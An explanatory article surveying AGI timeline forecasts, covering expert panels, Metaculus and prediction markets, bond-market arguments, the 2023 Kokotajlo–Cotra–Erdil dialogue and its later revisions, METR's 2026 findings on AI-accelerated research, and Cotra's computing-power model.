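Panellists answered one Wave 1 question again nine months later, which shows how the same people's views changed. They compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past technologies, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% moved down by more than one level. The superforecasters' larger change fits with their earlier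 date for AGI. In the first three waves, they had expected slightly less progress than experts did.

### When the panel is also the judge

There is no official record of whether AGI exists, so FRI plans to settle questions of this kind by asking the panel itself. Strictly speaking, Wave 8 participants forecast when more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045. FRI planned LEAP to last only three years, so unless it extends or revives the panel, there will be no panel to vote in most of the years that participants named.

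In Wave 1, FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. FRI asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked how many panellists would choose that scenario, not how likely it was.

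The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that this is a different quantity. A panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a fifth of their colleagues to call it rapid. The correct answer to FRI's question would then be 20%, even though the panellist thinks rapid progress has no chance.

Even asking for the probability that the panel will choose "rapid" would not have solved the problem. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

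FRI corrected its report to say that the average expert predicted 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't establish what respondents meant, because at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question and others probably did too. FRI defended asking what the panel would choose on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and FRI can't award accuracy prizes for forecasts that nobody can settle. titotal accepted this but wanted FRI to ask for people's own probabilities as well, which seems right. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, argued that the error had little effect on its main findings because several pieces of evidence supported each one.

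*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also argues that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Panellists who expected less progress than that had no scenario to choose, and the high starting point may have raised everyone's answers.

Wave 8's AGI question avoids the worst of these problems because FRI asked for a probability and a year instead of a share of votes. The answers still depend partly on what each panellist thinks of the others.

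### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, an online platform. For a question about a date, each user draws a curve that spreads probability over the coming years. The site averages the curves, giving more weight to recent ones, and publishes the median of the result. Users can update their forecasts at any time, so the published date reflects news much faster than a survey's does.

About 1,900 people have forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average at least 90% on exam questions from dozens of subjects with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

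| Metaculus forecast for the first general AI | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, with 1,499 forecasters | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Between May and October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

In 2020 the median forecast put general AI about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The median date then moved much closer, slipped back by a few years in 2025, and has since returned to about where it was before the slip. In October 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after mid-2045. Within a year, they gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2036.

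This date is hard to convert into one for remote work. As 80,000 Hours points out, the criteria are too strict because they include building a model car, which a remote worker never has to do, and robotics lags behind other abilities. They are also too loose because they don't require AI to work independently on a long project, so an AI could pass every part and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The best current models could probably pass the exam and programming parts already, so the November 2030 date depends mainly on the robot and the Turing test, which have little to do with filling a remote job.

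Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). According to The Decoder, its tests include exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and doing the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture. Users once expected this system in January 2026, but by mid or late 2026 Metaculus gave a median of September 2027. The tests sound modest now, but one difficulty is that a single system has to pass them all, and AI companies have little reason to spend time on an old video game.

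A smaller Metaculus question bears on the diffusion gap. Forecasters expect 39.7% of Americans to be in work five years after AGI, compared with about 60% today. If they are right, roughly a third of jobs would disappear within five years of AGI, far faster than electricity or the personal computer changed work. But only 28 people have answered the question, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 17.7% to 55.6%.

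People who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus are also unusually interested in AI, and interest seems to make a large difference. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. A year later Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had followed AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030. The release of ChatGPT in between explains some of the difference. Both groups had earned their reputations on questions about events a few months or years away, and that skill may not carry over to something as novel as AGI. AI systems that make forecasts have the same limitation. They now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but nobody yet knows how well they do on other kinds.

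### Betting on a date

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 40 cents, the price implies a chance of about 40%. Prices for contracts with different deadlines show how the implied chance rises over time, and the median forecast is the date at which the price passes 50 cents.

In January 2026, traders on Kalshi, an American exchange, gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030. Traders on Polymarket, another exchange, gave AGI by 2027 a 9% chance. Both figures come from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). They are hard to combine because the Kalshi contract covers only one company, and because the outcome of an AGI contract depends heavily on who decides whether AGI has arrived. A trader who is sure that AI will soon do any remote job might still avoid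 the Kalshi contract, expecting a different company to get there first.

*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market on Manifold that copies the Metaculus criteria, showed an expected year of 2036. This may be consistent with the 2030 median on Metaculus, because an expected year is a mean, and a small chance of a very late date can pull the mean well past the median.

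Prediction market prices are less reliable for distant events than for near ones. Small errors can last a long time, because a trader who thinks a contract for 2035 is slightly too cheap has to leave money in it for years to gain a few cents, when that money could earn interest elsewhere.

### What interest rates might reveal

Some economists think the bond market, which is vastly larger than any prediction market, contains a forecast of AGI. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if people expect transformative AI, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future income, which pushes rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, which has the same effect. Yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years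 were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

In the simplest version of the standard theory, the real rate is

r = ρ + g

where ρ is how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and g is the expected growth of consumption. With ρ at 1% and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. Now suppose everyone is certain that AI will raise growth to 30% a year starting in 20 years. A 30-year bond then covers 20 years at 3% and 10 years at 31%, which average to about 12%. Nobody could overlook a rate like that.

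The effect on interest rates shrinks quickly when people are unsure whether the boom will come. A bond pays the same amount either way, but the money is worth very little to someone who has become rich, so the bond's value today comes almost entirely from the future without a boom. The theory gives a 30-year rate of about 5.1% with a 50% chance of the boom, and only about 3.3% with a 10% chance. A chance of extinction affects rates in almost the same way. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors don't confidently expect transformative AI, but investors could still give it a 10% chance, because a small fear of long stagnation could lower rates enough to hide the effect completely.

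Economists have also disputed whether interest rates should rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings more of what people already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them later, so they have less reason to save. But growth can also bring new things to buy. If AI led to a treatment that added thirty healthy years to a person's life, many people would want to save for it, which would lower rates. People who fear extinction may also keep saving, because they would still have to repay any debts if the disaster never came.

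Another model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), gives the opposite result. It assumes that when AI takes over human work, the income goes to whoever controls the AI, and that wealthier households control more of the AI. Households therefore compete to build wealth before that happens. Owning capital also secures a share of the AI, so households accept a lower productive return on it, and lenders want higher interest to compensate for giving up that share. With current forecasts of AI's arrival, one-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Actual rates are far lower, so under these assumptions investors either don't share the forecasts or haven't acted on them.

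The bond market may be less reliable about AGI than about inflation, because even well-informed investors have a weak incentive to correct the price. If the market is wrong, an investor who knows better could, for example, borrow at today's low long-term rates, but would profit only when other investors change their minds. If they do so just before AI transforms the economy, the investor has paid interest for years and has little time to enjoy the gain. If AI kills everyone, there is no gain.

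The argument also concerns AI that makes growth explode or ends humanity, which is a much higher threshold than being able to do any remote job. Most American jobs can't be done from home, and companies may take years to adopt AI for those that can. An investor could therefore expect capable remote AI workers by 2030 but ordinary growth for a decade afterwards, and have no reason to demand a higher rate on a long-term bond.

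## Named experts' dates and the arguments behind them

In November 2023, three forecasters who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13 years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI gave 40. The forecasters debated these numbers in writing for three hours, with Oliver Habryka of the web forum LessWrong as moderator. Surveys and markets mostly produce dates without reasons, but here each person had to defend a date to two others who knew much the same facts. All three have since revised their views in public.

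### Three forecasts for the same jobs

All three started from the same kind of model. A forecaster estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could do the work, then estimates when a company will have that much. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed.

Kokotajlo put the amount fairly low, mainly because he expected short tasks, such as predicting the next word, to make up nearly all of the training. Longer tasks can take much longer to give feedback. Someone balancing a broom finds out within a second whether it's working, while someone running a company may wait a year. If an AI can learn long tasks only by practising them, training becomes enormously expensive. Kokotajlo thought that for every 100 trillion short tasks, 100 million or fewer tasks of about twelve days each would probably be enough. He also thought GPT-4 was not far from being able to work as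 a remote engineer at OpenAI. He could easily imagine AI reaching the 99% threshold in 2025, but he doubled the wait to reach 2027 because things usually take longer than he expects.

Cotra agreed with much of this, but she gave Kokotajlo's scenario about half the probability that he did. Models at the time were poor at learning something new from a few examples and behaved erratically on strange inputs. She didn't think either weakness would stop AI from replacing remote workers, but each might require a bigger model or more engineering. The products she had expected in 2021 also didn't arrive until 2023. She argued that over a period as short as four years, doubts like these can do little except push the date back, while twenty years leaves more time to overcome setbacks.

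Erdil gave the computing-power model a 50% chance of including all or most of what mattered. If it did, he would more or less agree with Cotra, but if it didn't, he saw no other clear route to AI of this kind and would use the timescale for a technology that people believe is possible but have no plan for building. An invented example shows how this produces such a late median. Suppose AI has an 85% chance of arriving within 40 years if the model is right, and a 15% chance if it is wrong. Weighting the two cases equally gives 50%, so the median is 40 years, even though half the weight is on a view close to Cotra's. Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

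Cotra thought the basic idea, that AI becomes more capable with more computing power, deserved a probability above 50%, because there are many ways for it to be true and because the people who came closest to forecasting when AI would get interesting had relied on it. She gave the roboticist Hans Moravec as an example. Erdil understood that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that machines would match the human brain by about 2010. He did not think this would count as a good forecast if it happened in 2037, since it would have taken 49 years instead of 22.

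### Where they disagreed

Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario to find out what would change the three forecasters' minds. It was somewhat faster than his median forecast and ended with superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. All three then estimated how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 after seeing each stage happen.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
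| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model can operate a computer from screenshots | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Mid-2024: its makers train it as an assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions treat it as a coworker, and AI researchers get about twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% |
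| 5. Early 2026: AI does nearly all of the leading company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's estimate stays low until stage 5, when it jumps from 30% to 95%. He read that stage as an AI doing basically all the work of an AI company, which he couldn't imagine without AGI. He said he might barely raise his estimate if the AI did only the research. Cotra's estimates rise steadily because she found the whole story plausible and mainly doubted its speed.

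The largest disagreement was about transfer, the ability to carry skills over to unfamiliar tasks. Human brains, for example, evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah but now build rockets and run companies. Cotra and Erdil both thought that language models had nothing like this ability and would not gain it in the next few years. For Erdil, this was a main reason to expect a long wait. He pictured the AI of the early 2030s as very good at some things and bizarrely bad at others, as GPT-4 was at noughts and crosses. When asked, he agreed that he would probably move much closer to Cotra's view if an AI trained on platform games and visual novels got decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play.

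Cotra thought AI could transform research even if its skills transferred only weakly to other kinds of work. She compared such an AI to a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon. An AI with similarly deep instincts for coding could take over an engineer's job and still learn an unrelated trade slowly. AI research could plausibly be automated this way, but the 99% threshold is harder to reach, because it covers thousands of occupations and training an AI separately for each would take longer.

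They also disagreed about how much an AI engineer would speed up AI research. Kokotajlo thought that a remote AI engineer working at ten times human speed would let OpenAI improve its algorithms roughly ten times as fast. Habryka asked whether engineering was the bottleneck, since more engineers don't produce more chips. Kokotajlo replied that about half of past progress had come from algorithms and that plenty of easy improvements remained. Cotra expected the tenfold gain to come eventually, after companies had rebuilt their work around the new systems.

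The supply of computing power affected the spread of their forecasts. In 2023 AI companies could scale up quickly by spending more. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which further growth would require new data centres and chip factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI would reach the 99% threshold before this fast phase ended, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. If AI didn't reach the threshold by then, the wait would probably be much longer, because computing power would grow more slowly.

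A commenter on Cotra and colleagues' dialogue worried that such a model would be too expensive to hire, because an hour of its work might cost around $200 if its running costs rose 300-fold along with its training budget. Kokotajlo replied that the price would be nearer $15 an hour, because much of the extra budget would go to training data, which doesn't make a model more expensive to run.

Finally, they disagreed about how much time to add for unforeseen obstacles. Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil applied it by multiplying the forecast, which adds more years to a long forecast than to a short one. Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. He pointed out that nobody who extends the trend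 from decades of steady improvement in computer chips halves its slope to allow for bad planning. He later said that caution should widen a forecast in both directions, since an event that seems ten years away might be five or twenty years away.

Cotra asked Erdil whether perfect emulations of a productive person would transform the economy. He said they would, but probably only after a few years, perhaps as many as ten, because people wouldn't start using them immediately.

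### How their side claims turned out

In Erdil's median scenario, AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in about five years, and a single AI company might earn $30 billion a year in ten. Both happened much sooner. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, twenty months after the dialogue. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, calculated that an AI company would reach $30 billion a year in 2026 if the trend continued, and one did.

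Erdil told readers of Cotra and colleagues that revenue had impressed him most, and he shortened his forecast for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30. Progress in mathematics and revenue had been two or three times faster than he expected, but he didn't shorten his forecast by that much because the abilities he thought remote work depended on, such as staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently, had improved at about the rate he predicted. This is a fair defence, but his original forecast was still too slow on the measures that anyone could easily check.

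Kokotajlo later commented that the world had roughly reached stage 4 of his scenario, a few months behind schedule. If he was right, Erdil's answers from 2023 would put the chance of AGI by 2027 at about 30%, or a little less because of the delay. Three years after their dialogue, the two men met again on a podcast, which Dwarkesh Patel summarises in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil now gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. That target is harder than AGI but has a later deadline, so his view has moved roughly as much as he said it would.

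He also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027. This is close to the result that he said in 2023 would change his mind. The important difference is that an AI might beat every game after long practice on each, which would not be evidence that it can transfer skills from one game to another.

Over dinner, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on another test. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought that within four years AI would probably be able to build and run most of them, while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Erdil thought AI probably wouldn't be able to do this within fifteen. Kokotajlo's four years end in November 2027, and he looks likely to be right. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's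 researchers already work similarly, directing the research and using AI models as assistants. But they can find and fix bad code themselves, while Kokotajlo would have to rely on the AI for that too.

### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published at least two dates for roughly the same event, the point when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Between 2023 and early 2025 most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

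| Forecaster | November 2023, for 99% of remote jobs | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2027, then 2029, for AGI | Superintelligence in 2027 |
| Cotra | About 2036 | About 2032 | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation |
| Erdil | About 2063 | About 2055 | Full automation in 2040 |

The events in the last column are more demanding than the automation of remote jobs, so Cotra and Erdil have shifted their forecasts by more than the difference between the dates. Cotra's 2025 date is approximate, based on her statement that her view was close to Greenblatt's. He had placed his view at the geometric mean of her 2023 forecast and Kokotajlo's. That is the square root of 4 × 13, or about 7 years, which gives 2032 when counted from early 2025.

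Cotra moved her forecast earlier because AI was improving twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take a person a few hours. In late 2023 she had helped fund new tests of such tasks and guessed that AI would master them in two to three years; it was on course to take one to one and a half. But she had also expected an assistant that could book flights and order shopping well enough for her to use, and none had appeared. She said she would have agreed with Kokotajlo if one had. The lack of one bothered him less because he expected good assistants to arrive only a year or two before superintelligence.

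By the time Rodriguez interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved later, to 2029. In early 2025 he had noted that large new models were arriving more slowly than he expected. Others were worried about how models learn. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that models don't learn on the job as an employee does. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. The next month another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that companies were paying for separate training in skills such as using a web browser or Excel, which he argued they wouldn't need to do if they were close to an AI that learned like a person.

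FutureSearch attributes the reversal in 2026 to rapid progress at Anthropic. It also notes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to move their date earlier next month should move it now. When everyone moves the same way for months, they are probably reacting too slowly to the news. Kokotajlo's return to 2027 suggests that his 2025 revision was mostly a response to a lull, though nobody will know until 2027 is over.

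### The arguments of November 2026

In early November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping to build it. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce this speed-up.

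A model's overall capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers sped up only the improvement in algorithms. If algorithms had supplied half of earlier progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or two and a half times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

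Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which in a standard economic formula gives

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays on its previous trend, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas first, so sustaining the faster pace takes more labour every month. Her best guess is that AI now gives Anthropic the equivalent of about ten times the labour, as if each researcher worked ten times as fast. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive.

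These gains could compound, because faster researchers build better AI, which speeds them up further. Cotra writes that on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year. But the estimate of labour depends heavily on the formula. If experiments mattered twice as much as labour, the same improvement in algorithms would need between 8 and 27 times the labour. The estimate's match with staff reports is also weak support, because people judge their own productivity poorly and METR collected the figures through informal polls and interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Cotra hasn't seen it.

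Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In 2023, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* described his timelines as "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, speaking for himself and not for the foundation, now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. He changed his mind because of METR's recent findings and how well AI was doing at research in mathematics and computer science. He said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. In lectures that month, Christiano (2026) argued in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that AI was starting to automate AI research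 as it had already automated mathematics.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He argues that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers, that it can do so in much of AI research, and that automated research would compress many years of progress into one.

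Patel still holds his earlier objection. When a reader complained that AI was not much use in a real job, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities and can't automate all white-collar work. His date for remote work therefore depends on automated researchers inventing an AI that can learn on the job. This is close to the route Cotra described in 2023, in which specialised AI speeds up research before general competence arrives. METR's findings are good evidence that this speed-up has begun, but much weaker evidence about whether general competence will follow.

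These forecasters are also not independent of each other. They belong to a small community, and Cotra and Christiano are married, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In early 2025 Cotra said that she deferred heavily to Greenblatt and people like him. Yet Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When several people who trust each other revise their dates after reading the same redacted report, their agreement is little more evidence than one careful person's reading of it.

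Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project also moved their dates after the report, and now give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks most people who changed their minds should have done so months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same speed-up all along. He also thinks some have now gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

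### The case for several decades

In 2025 Erdil still defended a date in the middle of the century. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as his median for the year when US economic growth exceeds 5%, presumably because of widespread AGI. That is close to his date for when AI could automate remote jobs, so he didn't expect a long delay between the two.

Erdil's case began with the supply of computing power. In the dialogue, he expected training runs to grow for another five to ten years, to between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ calculations, and then to run into shortages that money couldn't quickly fix. He didn't think an AI trained on that scale could replace people at most tasks. AI systems working as engineers would help with research, but they would still lose track of long problems, struggle to debug complicated code and have poor intuitions about which ideas were worth trying.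 Companies would then have to fix these weaknesses gradually, through better hardware and algorithms. When Kokotajlo asked why this should take 30 years rather than 3 or 300, Erdil admitted that he was mostly reporting the odds at which he would bet.

By November 2026 his median forecast for full automation was 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed on much more than Patel had expected, including that even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 warrants a serious plan. The best-known defender of multi-decade timelines now expects full automation in about 14 years, which considerably weakens the case for those timelines, although other people have begun defending some of his original arguments.

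The economist Robin Hanson defends the argument about transfer in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias. He writes that a country that trained all its people in mathematics would not get rich by selling mathematical advice, because demand for it is small and the skill helps little in other trades. He suspects that clever people have better brains, rather than a few general tricks that an AI could learn from mathematics and code. If so, companies will have to train AI in one field after another before it can replace workers generally. He also doubts that METR measured a lasting acceleration, since the companies might be tuning their models to the tests or benefiting from a one-off gain.

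Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that models handle much shorter tasks there than on METR's tests, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. This is a serious objection to any date extrapolated from test results. It doesn't directly contradict METR's findings about Anthropic, because Naam used little or no data from that company.

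The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, because jobs and institutions take time to adapt. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, which he says would be an exception to his view of AI as a normal technology. His argument is a reason to expect a long delay between AI becoming capable and being widely used, but not a reason to expect capable AI any later.

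In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI will ever be able to keep itself running without people, while Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent. This would be harder than doing any remote job, and much of their disagreement is about robots and physical know-how, which a remote worker doesn't need.

### What company leaders have said

The heads of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates, but for very different capabilities. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that an AI that seemed like "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation could come in "two or three years". He later expected a "country of geniuses" to arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes both statements.

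The second target is far higher. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* quotes Amodei defining powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. Such an AI would easily meet the 99% threshold for remote jobs, but one that could only hold a good conversation for an hour might not be able to do any of those jobs.

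*The Case for AGI by 2030* collects other statements from the winter of 2024–25. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to "probably three to five years away" in January, which would mean 2028 to 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", without giving a year. OpenAI has since set a more specific goal, an AI researcher by March 2028. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", also without giving a date. Nobody can show that an undated prediction was wrong, so Altman's and Wang's statements are of little use as forecasts.

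Company leaders, like their staff, know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic's recent acceleration, for example, is clear only when its unreleased models are included. But this knowledge is hard for outsiders to use. HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee told Patel that AI would beat humans at AI research within nine months. The employee said he had inside information but couldn't reveal it.

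They also have a lot of money at stake. *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025) compares them to promoters of fusion energy, who promise that utopia is one more round of investment away. Money can't be their only motive, since in September 2026 Amodei called for all the leading companies to slow down, which would reduce Anthropic's sales. But sincere people can also be biased. Cotra observed in early 2025 that company employees had the most practical experience with AI but seemed to think less rigorously about the arguments, and that some had wrongly predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. Another commenter on the dialogue replied that most of these employees don't work on getting the most out of AI agents, so their practical experience may be narrower than it sounds.

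The best available check on insiders' claims is an investigation by outsiders. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and confirmed that its progress had sped up. They depended on the company's cooperation, but their finding still makes it reasonable to take insiders fairly seriously about what AI is doing now. Insiders have much less of an advantage in predicting when AI will be able to do every remote job, because that depends on problems nobody has solved yet. They can be unsure even about the present. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in response to METR's report that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

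## Models that turn assumptions about AI research into dates

The computing-power model that Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil argued about in 2023 comes from a report Cotra published in 2020. She put a number on each part of the argument, so later forecasters could replace the numbers that turned out to be wrong. The AI Futures Project built its own model on hers, and its forecasters now give some of the earliest dates for AI that could do all remote work. Both models combine data with guesses, and a few of the guesses determine most of the result.

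### Cotra's computing-power model

Cotra's model compares the number of calculations needed to train a human-level AI with the supply, which in year *t* is

E(t) = S(t) × P(t) × A(t)

where S is the money a company will spend on one training run, P is the number of calculations a dollar buys, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms compared with those of 2020. Doubling A is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Forecasters call E "effective compute". Human-level AI arrives when E reaches R, the number of calculations it would take with the algorithms of 2020. If E starts at E₀ and grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

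log(R / E₀) / log(g)

Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations, but nobody knew how many it would take to train AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra combined several guesses in a weighted average, including one based on the computing capacity of the human brain. Her median date for such AI was about 2050.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's model with the research group Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, so she more or less foresaw the construction of giant data centres. She ignored the possibility that companies would also train models for longer. Her serious mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually about tripled each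 year. Over five years, that is roughly a 243-fold improvement instead of the 4-fold improvement she expected.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which researchers measured how many calculations it took to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times fewer, so the number had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress towards human-level AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a target that nobody has reached. This adjustment made her forecast worse, but 68% would also have been far too low. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements.

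The assumed rate of algorithmic improvement can change the forecast by years. Suppose R is 10³³, or ten billion times the compute used to train GPT-3. The computing power available for training grew about 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and the wait from 2020 is about 15 years. At the real rate of improvement, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and the wait is less than 10 years.

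Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, published an extended version in 2023 that allows for AI speeding up AI research. He divided research into many tasks and estimated the increase in effective compute needed to go from AI doing 20% of them to doing all of them. According to Alexander, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's inputs were also too cautious. The AI Futures Project reports that his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Epoch AI's similar model, GATE, gives 2034.

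Alexander's comparison doesn't test R, because nobody can check Cotra's five guesses until human-level AI exists. But R matters less when effective compute grows quickly. If that growth continues at 10.7-fold a year, needing ten times as many calculations delays the date by only about a year.

### The *AI 2027* model and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project still used effective compute, but estimated how much of it human-level AI would need from the results of AI tests instead of from comparisons with the brain. Its forecasters thought that by 2025 the test results were better evidence.

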